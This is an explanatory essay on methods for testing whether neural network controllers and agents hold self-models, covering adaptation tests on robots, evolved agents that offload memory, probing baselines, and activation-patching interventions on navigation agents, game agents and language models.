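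Another experiment comes closer to the comparison of histories. Liu and colleagues doubled the range of random variation in the simulated robots, gave the policy different amounts of time to adapt, and then measured how long the robot stayed upright in a six-second run, with 50,000 episodes per setting. All four body types stayed up longer after more time to adapt, even though the weights stayed the same. The result averages over many situations rather than comparing histories under one matched observation, but it is good evidence that the policy uses its history.

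### Changes that training did not include

A policy trained with both weak and strong motors could have learned a separate behaviour for each and a way to choose between them. It is harder to explain the policy's behaviour this way if it also adjusts successfully to a change that was absent from training.

Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, leaving it with three usable legs, although training had included no three-legged robots. The robot tipped forward, then shifted its weight back, and could walk after two to three seconds. On stilts that made its legs far longer relative to its body than any in training, it took a few unstable steps before walking steadily. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place at first, but after seven to eight seconds (tens of seconds, according to a figure caption) it began to swing its thighs widely and moved forward.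 Liu and colleagues demonstrated all of this on physical robots but reported no success rates.

However, "unfamiliar" is a matter of degree. Training had varied the robots' joint limits and control gains widely, and a locked knee resembles a joint with extreme limits. To show that an adjustment goes beyond the training range, an experimenter has to specify the range and how the new change falls outside it.

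When the experimenters locked the wheels of a rolling robot, the same policy switched to walking, and when they unlocked the wheels, it went back to rolling. Liu and colleagues explain the first switch by saying that the policy detects that its commands to the wheels no longer have the same effect. That would make the policy like B, but a rule like C's could also produce the switch, by moving away from any gait that falls short of the commanded speed. That rule doesn't explain the return to rolling as easily, because walking was working when the wheels were unlocked, though the wheels' own motion may have revealed that they were unlocked.

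Liu and colleagues also averaged the output of the network's second layer over 4,096 runs with four humanoid bodies. The averages were similar during the first second and formed four distinct clusters by the fifth. Liu and colleagues take this to show "embodiment-specific internal models". But different bodies also move differently, so the clusters could reflect the current movement rather than any estimate of the body.

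### Agents that keep information outside the network

A network can adjust its behaviour impressively without using an internal variable. Some of the best evidence comes from simulated agents whose networks were produced by artificial evolution, which copies and mutates the best-scoring networks over many generations. Because nobody designs the solution, evolution often finds one the experimenters had not thought of.

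Randall Beer evolved an agent that could tell circles from diamonds. According to *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012), he analysed the agent's dynamics and found no clear neural correlate of either shape. The distinction developed from the interaction between the agent's movement and its sensing.

In a later task, two objects of different sizes fell one after the other, and the agent had to catch the second if it was smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021) describes a 2008 study by Williams and colleagues in which some agents moved away from the first object by a distance that depended on its size. Their position then carried near-perfect information about that size, which the task seems to require the agent to remember. Other agents that were about as accurate did not use this strategy.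 In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, a talk on joint work with Williams, Beer reports that both "largely disembodied and strongly embodied strategies" evolve for this task. A tester who looked only at the number of correct catches could not tell which strategy an agent used.

Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, measured how well an agent can perform this way. Their simulated robot drove down a corridor past two green beacons, each on the left or the right, and then had to turn in the corresponding directions at two junctions, where it could no longer see the beacons. One version had no memory because its sensors connected directly to its motors. The best such robot still reached the correct end of the maze in 71.7% of trials, compared with about 25% for random turning. The best robots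 with internal neurons that retained some of their earlier activity reached 92.8%, or 96.3% if those neurons were also connected to one another.

*Making the Environment an Informative Place* describes how a robot without memory does this. It moves towards one side of the corridor when it sees a beacon, keeps its position and orientation relative to the walls, and later turns according to where it is. The robot is responding to its current sensor readings, which depend on the earlier beacons because it moved when it saw them, so it looks as if it remembers them.

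These agents stored facts about objects and beacons, but the same could happen with facts about the body. Suppose a robot with a weak left leg leans to the left, and its policy pushes harder on whichever side is lower. The robot would compensate for the weak leg within a step or two. An observer might conclude that the network had estimated the leg's strength, when the policy was only responding to the robot's posture.

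This is why an experimenter comparing π(a | o, h₁) with π(a | o, h₂) has to keep the observation the same. If the experimenter moved the maze robot to the middle of the corridor just before the first junction, the robot without memory would lose any information about the beacons that it had stored in its position. A robot that also kept the information in its internal neurons could still turn correctly. Likewise, the experimenter could hold the leaning robot upright and check whether it still pushed harder on the left.

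A cruder check is to disable the interior of the network. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) tried this on evolved agents, some of which had wiring based on a connectome, a map of an animal's neural connections. Setting the interior weights to zero lowered the agents' fitness by 18 to 23%, and shuffling them at random lowered it by 46 to 55%. The agents therefore did not rely only on the direct route from sensors to motors, though they kept most of their fitness without the interior weights. According to the paper, a simpler reflex might still have solved the task. Dependence on the interior also does not show that any variable there represents something.

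Harvey goes further and says that some robots have states, described in mental terms, that have no identifiable counterpart in the artificial brain alone. He compares them to a clock's running fast, which is not a state of any one cog. If he is right, an agent that passes the matched comparison may still have no single candidate variable. The comparison shows that the agent's hidden state depends on its history, but the relevant information may be spread over activity that can be understood only together with the body and surroundings.

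### What a failed test leaves open

A network can also have the variable the tester is looking for and still fail a behavioural test. If the cart is already at the target, B commands 0 whatever the value of g_est. The test then gives D = 0, although B's estimates differ after the two histories.

A test can end before the policy has had time to adapt. The robot with the shortened legs would have failed a five-second test. In another of Liu and colleagues' demonstrations, a robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third, with the earlier attempts still in the policy's memory. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have concluded that the policy could not adapt to this body.

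A network may also register a change and have no suitable response to it. A robot could track the loss of a leg and still fall because training never produced a three-legged gait. The recurrent network in the *LocoFormer* comparison scored only 0.37, but we can't tell from that score whether it failed to pick up the properties of each body or picked them up and couldn't use them to walk.

Average scores can also hide the use of internal states. Carvalho and Nolfi evolved ten robots of each type, and the types did not differ significantly overall. The advantage of internal neurons showed up in the best robots but not in the groups as a whole, because only a minority of runs came close to perfect performance.

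Finally, the variable may matter only for behaviour that the test doesn't measure. Blind navigation agents carry information about collisions that a score for reaching the goal would not reveal, and a language model might be able to predict its own answers even if ordinary conversation never requires it. A negative result therefore refutes only claims that the variable is used for the tested behaviour.

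### New damage for the three controllers

B and C behaved identically with motors of strength 1 and 0.5. A tester who doesn't know how they work can try a weaker motor, or one wired backwards so that its strength is −1. The tester can also weaken the motor for three moves and then repair it.

| Motor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8, 7, 6.1, 5.4 | 8, 7, 3.5, 1.75 | 8, 7, 5.25, 2.6 |
| −1 | 8, 12, 18, 27 | 8, 12, 6, 3 | 8, 12, 24, 72 |
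| 0.25 for three moves, then 1 | 8, 7, 6.1, 5.4, 2.7, 1.3, 0.7 | 8, 7, 3.5, 1.75, −1.75, −0.9, −0.4 | 8, 7, 5.25, 2.6, −2.6, 7.9, −55 |

At strength 0.25, the first command of −4 moves the cart by only 1. B divides −1 by −4, stores the result, 0.25, and next commands −14, which halves the remaining distance. C doubles k from 0.5 to 1 and commands −7, which is too weak, so it has to double k again. B needs one correction and C needs two, so this new damage distinguishes the two systems, which their earlier behaviour did not.

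B and C differ more once the motor is repaired. B overshoots once, measures the stronger motor and recovers. C still has k = 2 from when the motor was weak, so the cart ends up as far past the target as it had been short of it. Because the distance hasn't shrunk, C doubles k again, and the cart moves farther and farther from the target. A copes with the repair because it never adjusted to the damage, so coping with a repair is informative only for a controller that has already adapted to the weakness.

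The reversed motor has a parallel in human movement. *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* discusses a theory that the brain estimates ∂e/∂u, the change in the error e for a small change in the command u, which for the cart is g. According to the theory, people can adapt to magnifying goggles without revising the estimate, because magnification leaves the sign of ∂e/∂u unchanged, but they have to estimate it again to adapt to reversing prisms, which flip the sign. In the experiments, people learned to correct their arm movements in the right direction under such a reversal. C can only make its commands larger, so it never adapts to a reversed motor.

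B's success on all three tests doesn't show that it has a model of its motor. The tests exposed a weakness in C's doubling rule, and a designer can repair that weakness without adding an estimate of the motor. Suppose a new version of C measures the fraction f of the distance to the target that the last move covered, counting movement away from the target as negative. It then replaces k with 0.5k/f. At strength 0.25, the first move covers one eighth of the distance, so k goes from 0.5 to 2, and the next command is −14, just like B's. With the reversed motor, f is −0.5, k becomes −0.5, and the command is 6, again like B's.

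The match is exact for every motor strength other than zero. A command of −kx covers the fraction f = gk, so the new value of k is 0.5k/(gk) = 0.5/g, which is the value B uses once it has measured g. As long as the carts only have to reach the target, no kind of motor damage will make them move differently. B's measurement of g still gives the distance a command of 1 would move the cart, but no part of the new version of C gives that distance.

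## Look for an internal variable that tracks the property

The improved version of C issues the same commands as B with every motor, so a tester who can only watch the cart can't tell the two controllers apart. A tester who can also record activations can check each one for a variable that tracks the motor's strength. The usual tool is a probe, which is easy to fit. Most of the difficulty is knowing what to compare its score with.

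### Fitting a probe

Suppose a walking robot has a weak knee motor in some runs and a normal one in others, and an experimenter wants to know whether the policy's hidden state records the difference. The experimenter runs the trained policy many times with its weights fixed, saves the hidden state at every step, and labels each one "weak" or "normal". The policy never receives these labels. In simulation, labeling is easy because the experimenter sets the motor's strength.

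The experimenter then fits the probe to some of the recordings and measures its accuracy on the rest. The two sets should come from different runs, and preferably from different bodies or buildings. Neighbouring steps of one run are nearly identical, so a probe could get a step right by memorising the one before it. Wijmans and colleagues fitted the collision probe for their blind navigation agents to a million recorded steps and tested it on 20,000 steps from other houses.

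Accuracy is misleading if one label is much more common. If the knee is normal in 90% of the recorded steps, a probe that always outputs "normal" is right 90% of the time. The experimenter can use equal numbers of both labels, or report the probe's recall, which is the share of weak-knee steps that it labels correctly.

The complexity of the probe also matters. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, whereas a probe with its own layers can combine them in more complicated ways. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a long disagreement over which to use. Some researchers prefer simple probes because a complex one may infer features that the network never uses. Others reply that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for weighing accuracy and complexity together, since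 a researcher can easily get a good score on either one alone. For self-models, a linear probe is usually the better choice because the network's next layer could extract the same information.

### Three baselines

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Comparing the score with guessing is easiest but least useful, because a probe can beat guessing for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

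One such reason is that the property may be visible in the network's input. A hidden state can't contain more information about a property than the network has received. If z is the property, h_t the hidden state at step t, and o and a are observations and actions, then

I(z; h_t) ≤ I(z; o₁, …, o_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1}),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another. A probe therefore measures what the network kept and how easy it is to read. To separate this from what the network is receiving anyway, the experimenter fits a probe of the same size to the current observation. If that probe does just as well, the hidden state may only be passing the observation along.

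Another baseline is a network with the same structure and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to depend on the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the huge number of comparisons. In the 2025 paper, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe of its activations could tell positive from negative sentences to some extent, although the network had learned nothing. This is possible because random weights scramble the information in an input without destroying it, so a probe can partly recover it.

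The remaining baseline tests the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help with these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

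| Network | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real labels and more than 21 points on the random ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its high accuracy. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still reached 97.2% on the real labels, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. The probe of ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the probe of the random network, but its selectivity is much higher, which suggests that the probe of the random network relied more on recognising individual words.

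High selectivity is slightly weaker evidence that the network encodes the property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, suggests. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same random label, so the two tasks differ in more than their connection to grammar. The score on random labels also depends on the network. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), that score dropped substantially when random weights replaced the trained ones, but among the linear probes in the table above, it is highest for the random network.

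For the robot, the experimenter would randomly label each simulated body, rather than each word, "weak" or "normal". A probe could learn these labels only by recognising individual bodies. It can't recognise bodies it has never encountered, so testing on new bodies already prevents this kind of memorising.

Even with that precaution, a probe can use other shortcuts. If robots with weak knees tend to fall early, most recordings from late in a run come from healthy robots, and a probe could do well by estimating how long the run has lasted. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict a language model's success or failure from hidden states at different positions, so they could have scored well by detecting the position and predicting its typical success rate. The experimenters therefore shuffled the real labels among states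 at the same position and fitted new probes to the shuffled labels. All 50 of the main probes did better than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Shuffling labels among recordings from the same point in the robots' runs would likewise expose a probe that only estimates elapsed time.

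A baseline also needs as much data as the probe it is compared with. *Excess Separability* (2026) tested this on simulated data with no signal. When the baseline had half as many examples as the probe, the method's false positive rate was 21.7%, compared with 6.7% when the numbers were equal.

### Available information and use

If a probe of the robot's hidden state beats all three baselines, the state contains information about the knee in a form the probe can read, and training helped put it there. This doesn't show that the policy uses the information. As Belinkov points out, researchers train the network and the probe in separate steps, and the probe's score has no connection to the network's output.

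*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks whose task required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, with networks whose task did not. The property was useless to the second group because it had the same value in all of their training examples. Probes still learned to predict the property about equally well from both kinds of network, so a high probe score isn't evidence that the task needs the property. Similarly, a weak knee changes how a robot moves and what its sensors report, so a hidden state that summarises the sensor readings will probably reflect the knee whether or not the policy uses that information. This is why the probes for planned moves in Sokoban needed an intervention to back them up.

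### Collisions and maps in blind navigation agents

The blind agents trained by Wijmans and colleagues reached 95.1% of their goals in unfamiliar houses. Agents limited to their latest observation almost never succeeded, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps. The hidden state must therefore carry useful information from the past.

One candidate is a record of collisions. The linear probe detected them with 98% accuracy, although the agents had no collision sensor. An agent can infer a collision when a forward move changes its position by less than the usual 25 centimetres. It needs two observations to do this, because each one includes its current position and last action but not its previous position. A linear probe would detect collisions poorly from those two observations alone, because the direction in which the position should change depends on the agent's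 heading, so the network seems to have made the comparison itself.

The 98% is still less impressive than it looks. Wijmans and colleagues compare it with the 50% expected from guessing, but turning on the spot doesn't cause collisions, and the last action is one of the network's inputs. A probe that only recognised turns would therefore get every turning step right. An untrained network taken along the same paths would have been a better comparison.

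Their follow-up is more convincing. They refitted the probe with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero, then kept only the ten of 3,072 activations with the largest weights. Those ten were enough for 96% accuracy. In a two-dimensional plot of the ten activations, the steps formed four groups: collisions, free forward moves, and two groups of turns. A network with random weights would probably have spread the information over many more activations, so this arrangement more likely came from training.

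Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether the memory contains a map of the house. They trained a decoder to turn the agent's final hidden state into a floor plan showing where the agent could walk within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area that both it and the true plan mark as walkable by the area that either marks. The score averaged 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an agent with random weights.

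This decoder is far larger than a linear probe, and it learned how houses are usually laid out. For instance, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder tended to draw a second wall parallel to the first, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that such knowledge contributes to the plans it draws. But the decoder for the untrained agent could learn the same patterns, so the 20-point difference has to come from the trained agent's memory.

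The same analysis gave no clear answer for agents with a depth camera. The trained agent did slightly worse than the untrained one on the overlap score (40.1% against 42.9%), but better on a measure that gives equal weight to walkable and blocked areas (61.8% against 53.1%). Without the untrained agent for comparison, the 40.1% would have looked like a better map than the blind agent's 32.5%, although the two tests used different houses. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that a sighted agent may keep a sparser record because it can fill in the details by looking.

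In the most striking experiment, a second agent received a copy of the first agent's final memory and had the same starting point and goal. The first agent's path efficiency (the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, or 0 for failure) averaged 62.9%, and the second agent's averaged 85.0%. The second agent cut out detours and sometimes crossed parts of the house that the first had never visited. It did equally well when it had to travel from the goal back to the start, which would be surprising if the memory were only a list of moves.

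Only part of the 22-point gain came from the memory. The second agent attempted only the routes that the first had completed, and leaving out the first agent's failures would by itself raise its average to about 66%. Wijmans and colleagues ran fairer comparisons, in which the second agent started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained agent led along the same path. The second agent scored about 13 points higher with the trained agent's memory than with either of these.

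The experimenters conclude that the agents build and use map-like representations. The transplant is better evidence that the agents build these representations than that they use them. The experimenters trained the second agent to navigate with transplanted memories, so it was in effect a very powerful probe that produced routes instead of labels. Its shortcuts show that the first agent's memory held enough information for a better route. The first agent never made the trip twice, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it would have used the information the same way.

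A map is also mainly about the house. The agent's own position is more relevant to a self-model, but its current position is one of the inputs, so past positions, which the network has to remember, are a better target. Wijmans and colleagues could decode where an agent had been 100 steps earlier with an average error of about 1 metre. Decoders that received a hidden state from a different run were off by 3.2 metres. This is a good baseline because it shows how much a decoder can guess from the way agents usually move. Positions visited during a detour were harder to recover, so the memory does not seem to be a complete log.

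### A game agent's position

In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) decoded the current position of agents that play a simplified version of the dungeon game NetHack. An agent has to find a staircase in a 15-by-15-square room that may also contain monsters and hidden traps that teleport it. The researchers take successful decoding as a sign of rudimentary models of the world and the self. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that consciousness requires both, but the researchers don't claim that their agents are conscious.

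In the first experiment, the screen does show the agent's position. The agents had no memory and received the whole map, including the symbol that marks the agent, plus a close-up of the surrounding squares. Immertreu and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may simply have picked up the position from this input. But linear probes of the convolutional layers named the correct row or column only about 34% of the time in an unlit room with monsters and traps. In a lit room with traps, they managed less than 9%, when guessing would give 6.7%. Since the probes could barely find a position that was in the input, a low score on its own is poor evidence that a network lacks information.

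The later experiments removed the map and gave the agents a memory. Each agent received only a small square of the room centred on itself, and the researchers left out recordings from places where a wall was in view. The table shows the results for the most accurate probes, which had three layers and read the part of the memory called the cell state. The chance levels come from Immertreu and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

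| Room | 5×5 view (chance 9.1%) | 3×3 view (chance 7.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| No monsters or traps | 37.4% | 59.7% |
| Monsters | 67.4% | 54.7% |
| Traps | 47.3% | 36.3% |
| Monsters and traps, unlit | 30.4% | 30.4% |

The current screen can't explain these scores as directly. Memory is a plausible explanation, since an agent that passed a wall three steps ago and remembers its moves has the information to work out its position. But the chance levels are correct only if the agents spend equal time in every row and column. If an agent usually crosses the middle of the room, a probe can beat chance by always predicting the middle.

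Habits of this kind might also explain the odd pattern in the table. Monsters raised the accuracy by 30 points with the larger view and lowered it by 5 with the smaller one. The researchers trained a separate agent for each kind of room, so each column compares agents that may move quite differently. They report very little variation, but only across repeated training of the probes, which doesn't show how much a newly trained agent would differ. The baselines of Wijmans and colleagues would have helped here, especially an untrained network taken along the same paths. Immertreu and colleagues agree that their results don't separate a self-model from a world model, and they leave interventions to future work.

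### When a probe finds too little

Ye, an independent researcher, reports the opposite problem in *From Prediction to Self*. The study's small network predicts a four-channel signal, and its actions change one of the channels. The disconnection test had suggested that the network accounts for its own effect on the signal.

Ye then tested whether the hidden state records that the network has recently acted. Bursts of action alternated with quiet periods, and each step had one of three labels: acting, recently acted (the 50 steps after a burst) or quiet. A linear probe found only 12.3% of the "recently acted" steps, although an extra training objective had pushed the network to separate the three labels. Ye calls the mismatch between this result and the network's predictions the encoding gap.

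Someone who relied on the probe alone might have wrongly concluded that the network takes no account of its actions. However, the two findings concern different properties. To predict the next observation, the network has to allow for what it is doing now. The probe looked for traces of an action that was already over, which may no longer have been relevant to the prediction. A separate probe for "acting now" reached 70%, but Ye attributes this to the observation, which shows the action while it lasts.

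Ye also argues that the record of recent action is absent rather than hard to read, because a more complex probe found only 1.4% of the steps. That figure is weak evidence, since Ye reports that this probe gave the most common answer almost every time. A slowly updated average of the network's activity raised the figure to as much as 34%, so the activity probably did contain some trace of recent action.

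The figure rose to 56.5% when Ye gave the network one more input, a fading trace of its own actions:

τ(t) = 0.95·τ(t−1) + 0.05·|a(t)|.

Ye concludes that a network needs a dedicated channel of this kind to form an explicit representation of its actions. But the probe may only be picking up τ from the current input. In a quiet period τ shrinks by 5% per step and still has about 8% of its initial value after 50 steps, so the input itself now shows whether the network acted recently. If the raw-input baseline, a probe of τ alone, also found 56.5% of the steps, the hidden state would have added nothing to what the input already shows.

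Ye's strongest evidence for a lasting self-representation is a retention test. An extra objective trained the network to encode whether it was acting at that moment, and accuracy reached 95.3%. A control network, whose actions had similar statistics but did not depend on its own state, reached 91.9%. Ye then removed the objective, froze all the weights and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was 94.9% in the first network but fell to 53.9% in the control. Ye interprets this to mean that a network keeps a representation of its own action only if it helps the network predict.

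All the weights were fixed during those 5,000 steps, so usefulness could only have mattered earlier, by shaping the weights in training. Current input is a simpler explanation for the 94.9%, because an action changes the signal that the network observes, and Ye acknowledges that "acting now" stays anchored in the present observation. Ye argues that the network had to remember its action because the effect arrived two steps late in this experiment. But if a burst lasts much longer than two steps, most of it still shows in the signal.

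Current input less clearly explains the control's collapse. It would explain the collapse if the substitute actions had weaker or less regular effects on what the control network observed. Fitting a probe to only the current observation, for both networks, would show how much of the difference current input leaves unexplained. Ye's results for "recently acted" fit the current-input explanation. The observation stops showing an action once it ends, and accuracy for that property fell from 80% to 70% after training for it stopped. Most of Ye's figures come from a single run.

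### Probing the controllers

The three controllers are simple enough that we can calculate what a linear probe would find. Suppose the motor's strength g is equally likely to be any value between 0.25 and 1, and the tester records each controller after two moves. The table shows how much of the variation in g a linear probe can explain, first when the cart always starts at 8, then when it starts equally often on either side of the target.

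| What the probe reads | Cart starts at 8 | Cart starts on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Cart's position (the raw input) | over 99% | 0% |
| A's command | over 99% | 0% |
| B's g_est | 100% | 100% |
| C's k | 67% | 67% |
| Improved C's k | 88% | 88% |

A stores nothing about g. As before, its command looks like a record of the motor only when the starting point is fixed. The cart's position gives exactly the same scores, so A has added nothing to its input. When the start varies, a more complex probe could still learn a little from the size of A's command, but it could learn just as much from the raw input.

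B stores g itself, while C stores it only to within a factor of two, because k can only double. After two moves, k is 1 if g is at least 0.5 and 2 if g is smaller. When k is 1, the motor's strength could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so the probe's best estimate is always 0.75.

The improved C sets k to 0.5/g, so k determines g exactly. It scores 88% because recovering g from k requires division, which a linear probe can't do. If the tester had chosen to decode 1/g instead, the improved C would have scored 100% and B 88%.

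## Change the variable and see whether control changes as predicted

A probe that beats its baselines shows that a variable tracks the motor's strength, but not that the controller uses it. To test for use, an experimenter can give the variable a false value, for example by setting it in a healthy robot's hidden state to the value it has when the knee is weak. If the policy uses the variable as its estimate of the knee's strength, the robot should push too hard with its healthy knee. Changing a variable that only summarises the sensor readings wouldn't produce this mistake.

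An intervention can count against a promising probe. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained probes to predict which animal a language model would mention in the next sentence of a story, then changed the features the probes found. The paper requires a planning feature to affect the planned word. These features didn't seem to do so, and the paper judges it unlikely that the model was planning the animal. The result isn't conclusive, because if several features represent the plan, an experimenter may have to change all of them to get a strong effect.

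### The procedure

The best source of a false value is another run, because the network has then produced that value itself. The experimenter records one hidden state from a run with a weak knee and another from a run with a healthy knee. If the candidate variable is a direction v in the hidden state (a list of weights, scaled to length 1), its value in a hidden state h is v · h. To give the healthy robot the weak-knee value, the experimenter replaces its hidden state with

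h_new = h_healthy + (v · h_weak − v · h_healthy) v.

This operation, called patching, changes only the component along v. It also works for language models, for example with a direction that tracks how surprising a text is.

Before running the patched network, the experimenter should predict both the direction and the size of the effect. Let u_healthy and u_weak be the commands that the policy issues from the two original hidden states when the current observation is the same, and u_new its command after patching. Then

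R = (u_new − u_healthy) / (u_weak − u_healthy)

is 1 if the robot now acts exactly as it would with a weak knee, 0 if nothing changes, and negative if the command moves the wrong way. The experimenter can also try several values, since a policy that estimates the knee's strength should respond by degrees.

Almost any large change to a hidden state will alter behaviour somehow, so R needs comparisons. One comparison is to change the hidden state by the same amount in random directions. Another is to replace the entire hidden state. In a recurrent policy, full replacement gives R = 1 automatically if the observation stays the same, because the network can access the past only through its hidden state. Full replacement shows the whole effect of the robot's history, and the candidate variable should account for the part of that effect that concerns the knee.

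The experimenter can also remove the variable by holding it at its average value. A robot that relies on it to adapt should still walk with a knee of average strength but no longer adjust to a weak one. The experimenter should also check for side effects. If the patched robot also loses its balance or stops heading for its destination, the patch may simply have damaged the network.

### The right behaviour through the wrong pathway

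Patching along a direction that the network never uses can produce exactly the predicted behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it always equals x. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first tracks the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

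Suppose the input is 1 and an experimenter patches in the value from a run with input 3, along a direction that weights the first two units equally. The first unit rises from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as the experimenter predicted. A probe would confirm that this direction tracks the input, because the first unit does. But the first unit is disconnected from the output. The patch changed the output only because it used the difference in the first unit between the two runs to activate the second, which stays dormant on ordinary inputs.

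Two checks reveal the problem. If the experimenter completely replaces the first two units with their values from the other run, 3 and 0, the output stays at 1. Patching only the second unit also leaves the output unchanged, because that unit is 0 in both runs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. If a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and stops just before naming the person John gave milk to, the model adds "Mary", partly by using information about which name came first. The researchers searched for directions that carry this information, then patched in values from sentences with the names in the opposite order. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. A value above 100% means the average preference reversed.

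| What the patch replaced | Inside one layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The direction found there passes both checks, while the direction found inside the layer loses most of its effect in one check and all of it in the other. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so such a search can find one that training did not create.

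They acknowledge that the layer may instead contain two directions that carry the information but normally cancel out. They think this is less likely, partly because such directions should turn up in almost any layer between two parts of a network that communicate. Their judgement also assumes that the network's own components are the right units of explanation. In the three-unit example, a change of coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one.

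The search method contributes to the problem. Distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues used, trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared patching along such directions with patching the whole state. In one small language model judging film reviews, patching along a trained direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing that entire state. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a patch's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole patch, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the whole state's effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects.

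R = 3 is therefore no better as evidence than R = 1. But a direction can have a larger effect than the whole state without being misleading. The residual-stream direction in the table is one example.

Researchers disagree about how often interventions work through the wrong pathway. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention put networks into states they don't normally produce, which can be harmless or misleading depending on what the experimenter wants to claim. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change. In a task that required choosing "he" or "she", distributed alignment search usually found the planted pathways when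 they involved unusual activity in single units. Those pathways supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the search's successes. Measuring the distance between an altered state and the nearest natural one didn't help identify these cases.

A better test was to rerun the intervention while keeping every later unit within its range in ordinary runs that give the same answer. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on activity that doesn't normally occur. By this test, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models were suspect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but for that task Liu and Chen had deliberately kept the search from using the direction that the model normally uses. The test is unreliable when each unit stays in its usual range and only the combination is unusual.

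When testing for a self-model, it is safer to choose the candidate variable with a probe before any steering than to train a direction until it produces the predicted behaviour. Success is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom, and there are proofs that completely unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm.

### Steering a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues chose their directions in this safer way, using probes that predicted the agent's behaviour. One property, Agent Approach Direction, concerns the agent itself. It records the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square of the board, or "never". Experimenters can label the squares only after the game is over, and the labels depend on the agent, because another agent might take a different route across the same board. A second property, Box Push Direction, records which way the agent will next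 push a box off each square.

Each probe has only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers. The right answer for most squares is "never", so Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, and averaged it over the five answers. For the agent's own moves, the average is 0.80, 0.86 and 0.85 in the network's three layers, compared with 0.23 for a probe of the raw observation at the same square.

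The baseline of 0.23 is easy to beat because the raw observation of a square shows only what is on it, while the hidden state there can contain information from the rest of the board. Including the eight surrounding squares raises the raw baseline to 0.46, which is still far below the scores for the hidden state, so the network has computed much of the route. The hidden-state scores rose early in training, around when the agent began to benefit from extra computing time before its first move.

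Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from all of a layer's activations. These probes had 10,240 weights but did only modestly better than probes of the raw board. The plan seems to be more like a set of arrows drawn on the board.

The network revises these arrows before it acts. In some levels, the agent starts next to a box, and pushing it onto a nearby target would block a corridor with another box and target at the far end. At first the decoded plan includes this push. If the experimenters make the agent wait, the planned route grows backwards from the end of the corridor. Once the route reaches the entrance, the plan changes and the agent pushes the first box out of the way. With a corridor two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting,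 but with 14 squares it needed three extra steps to do so.

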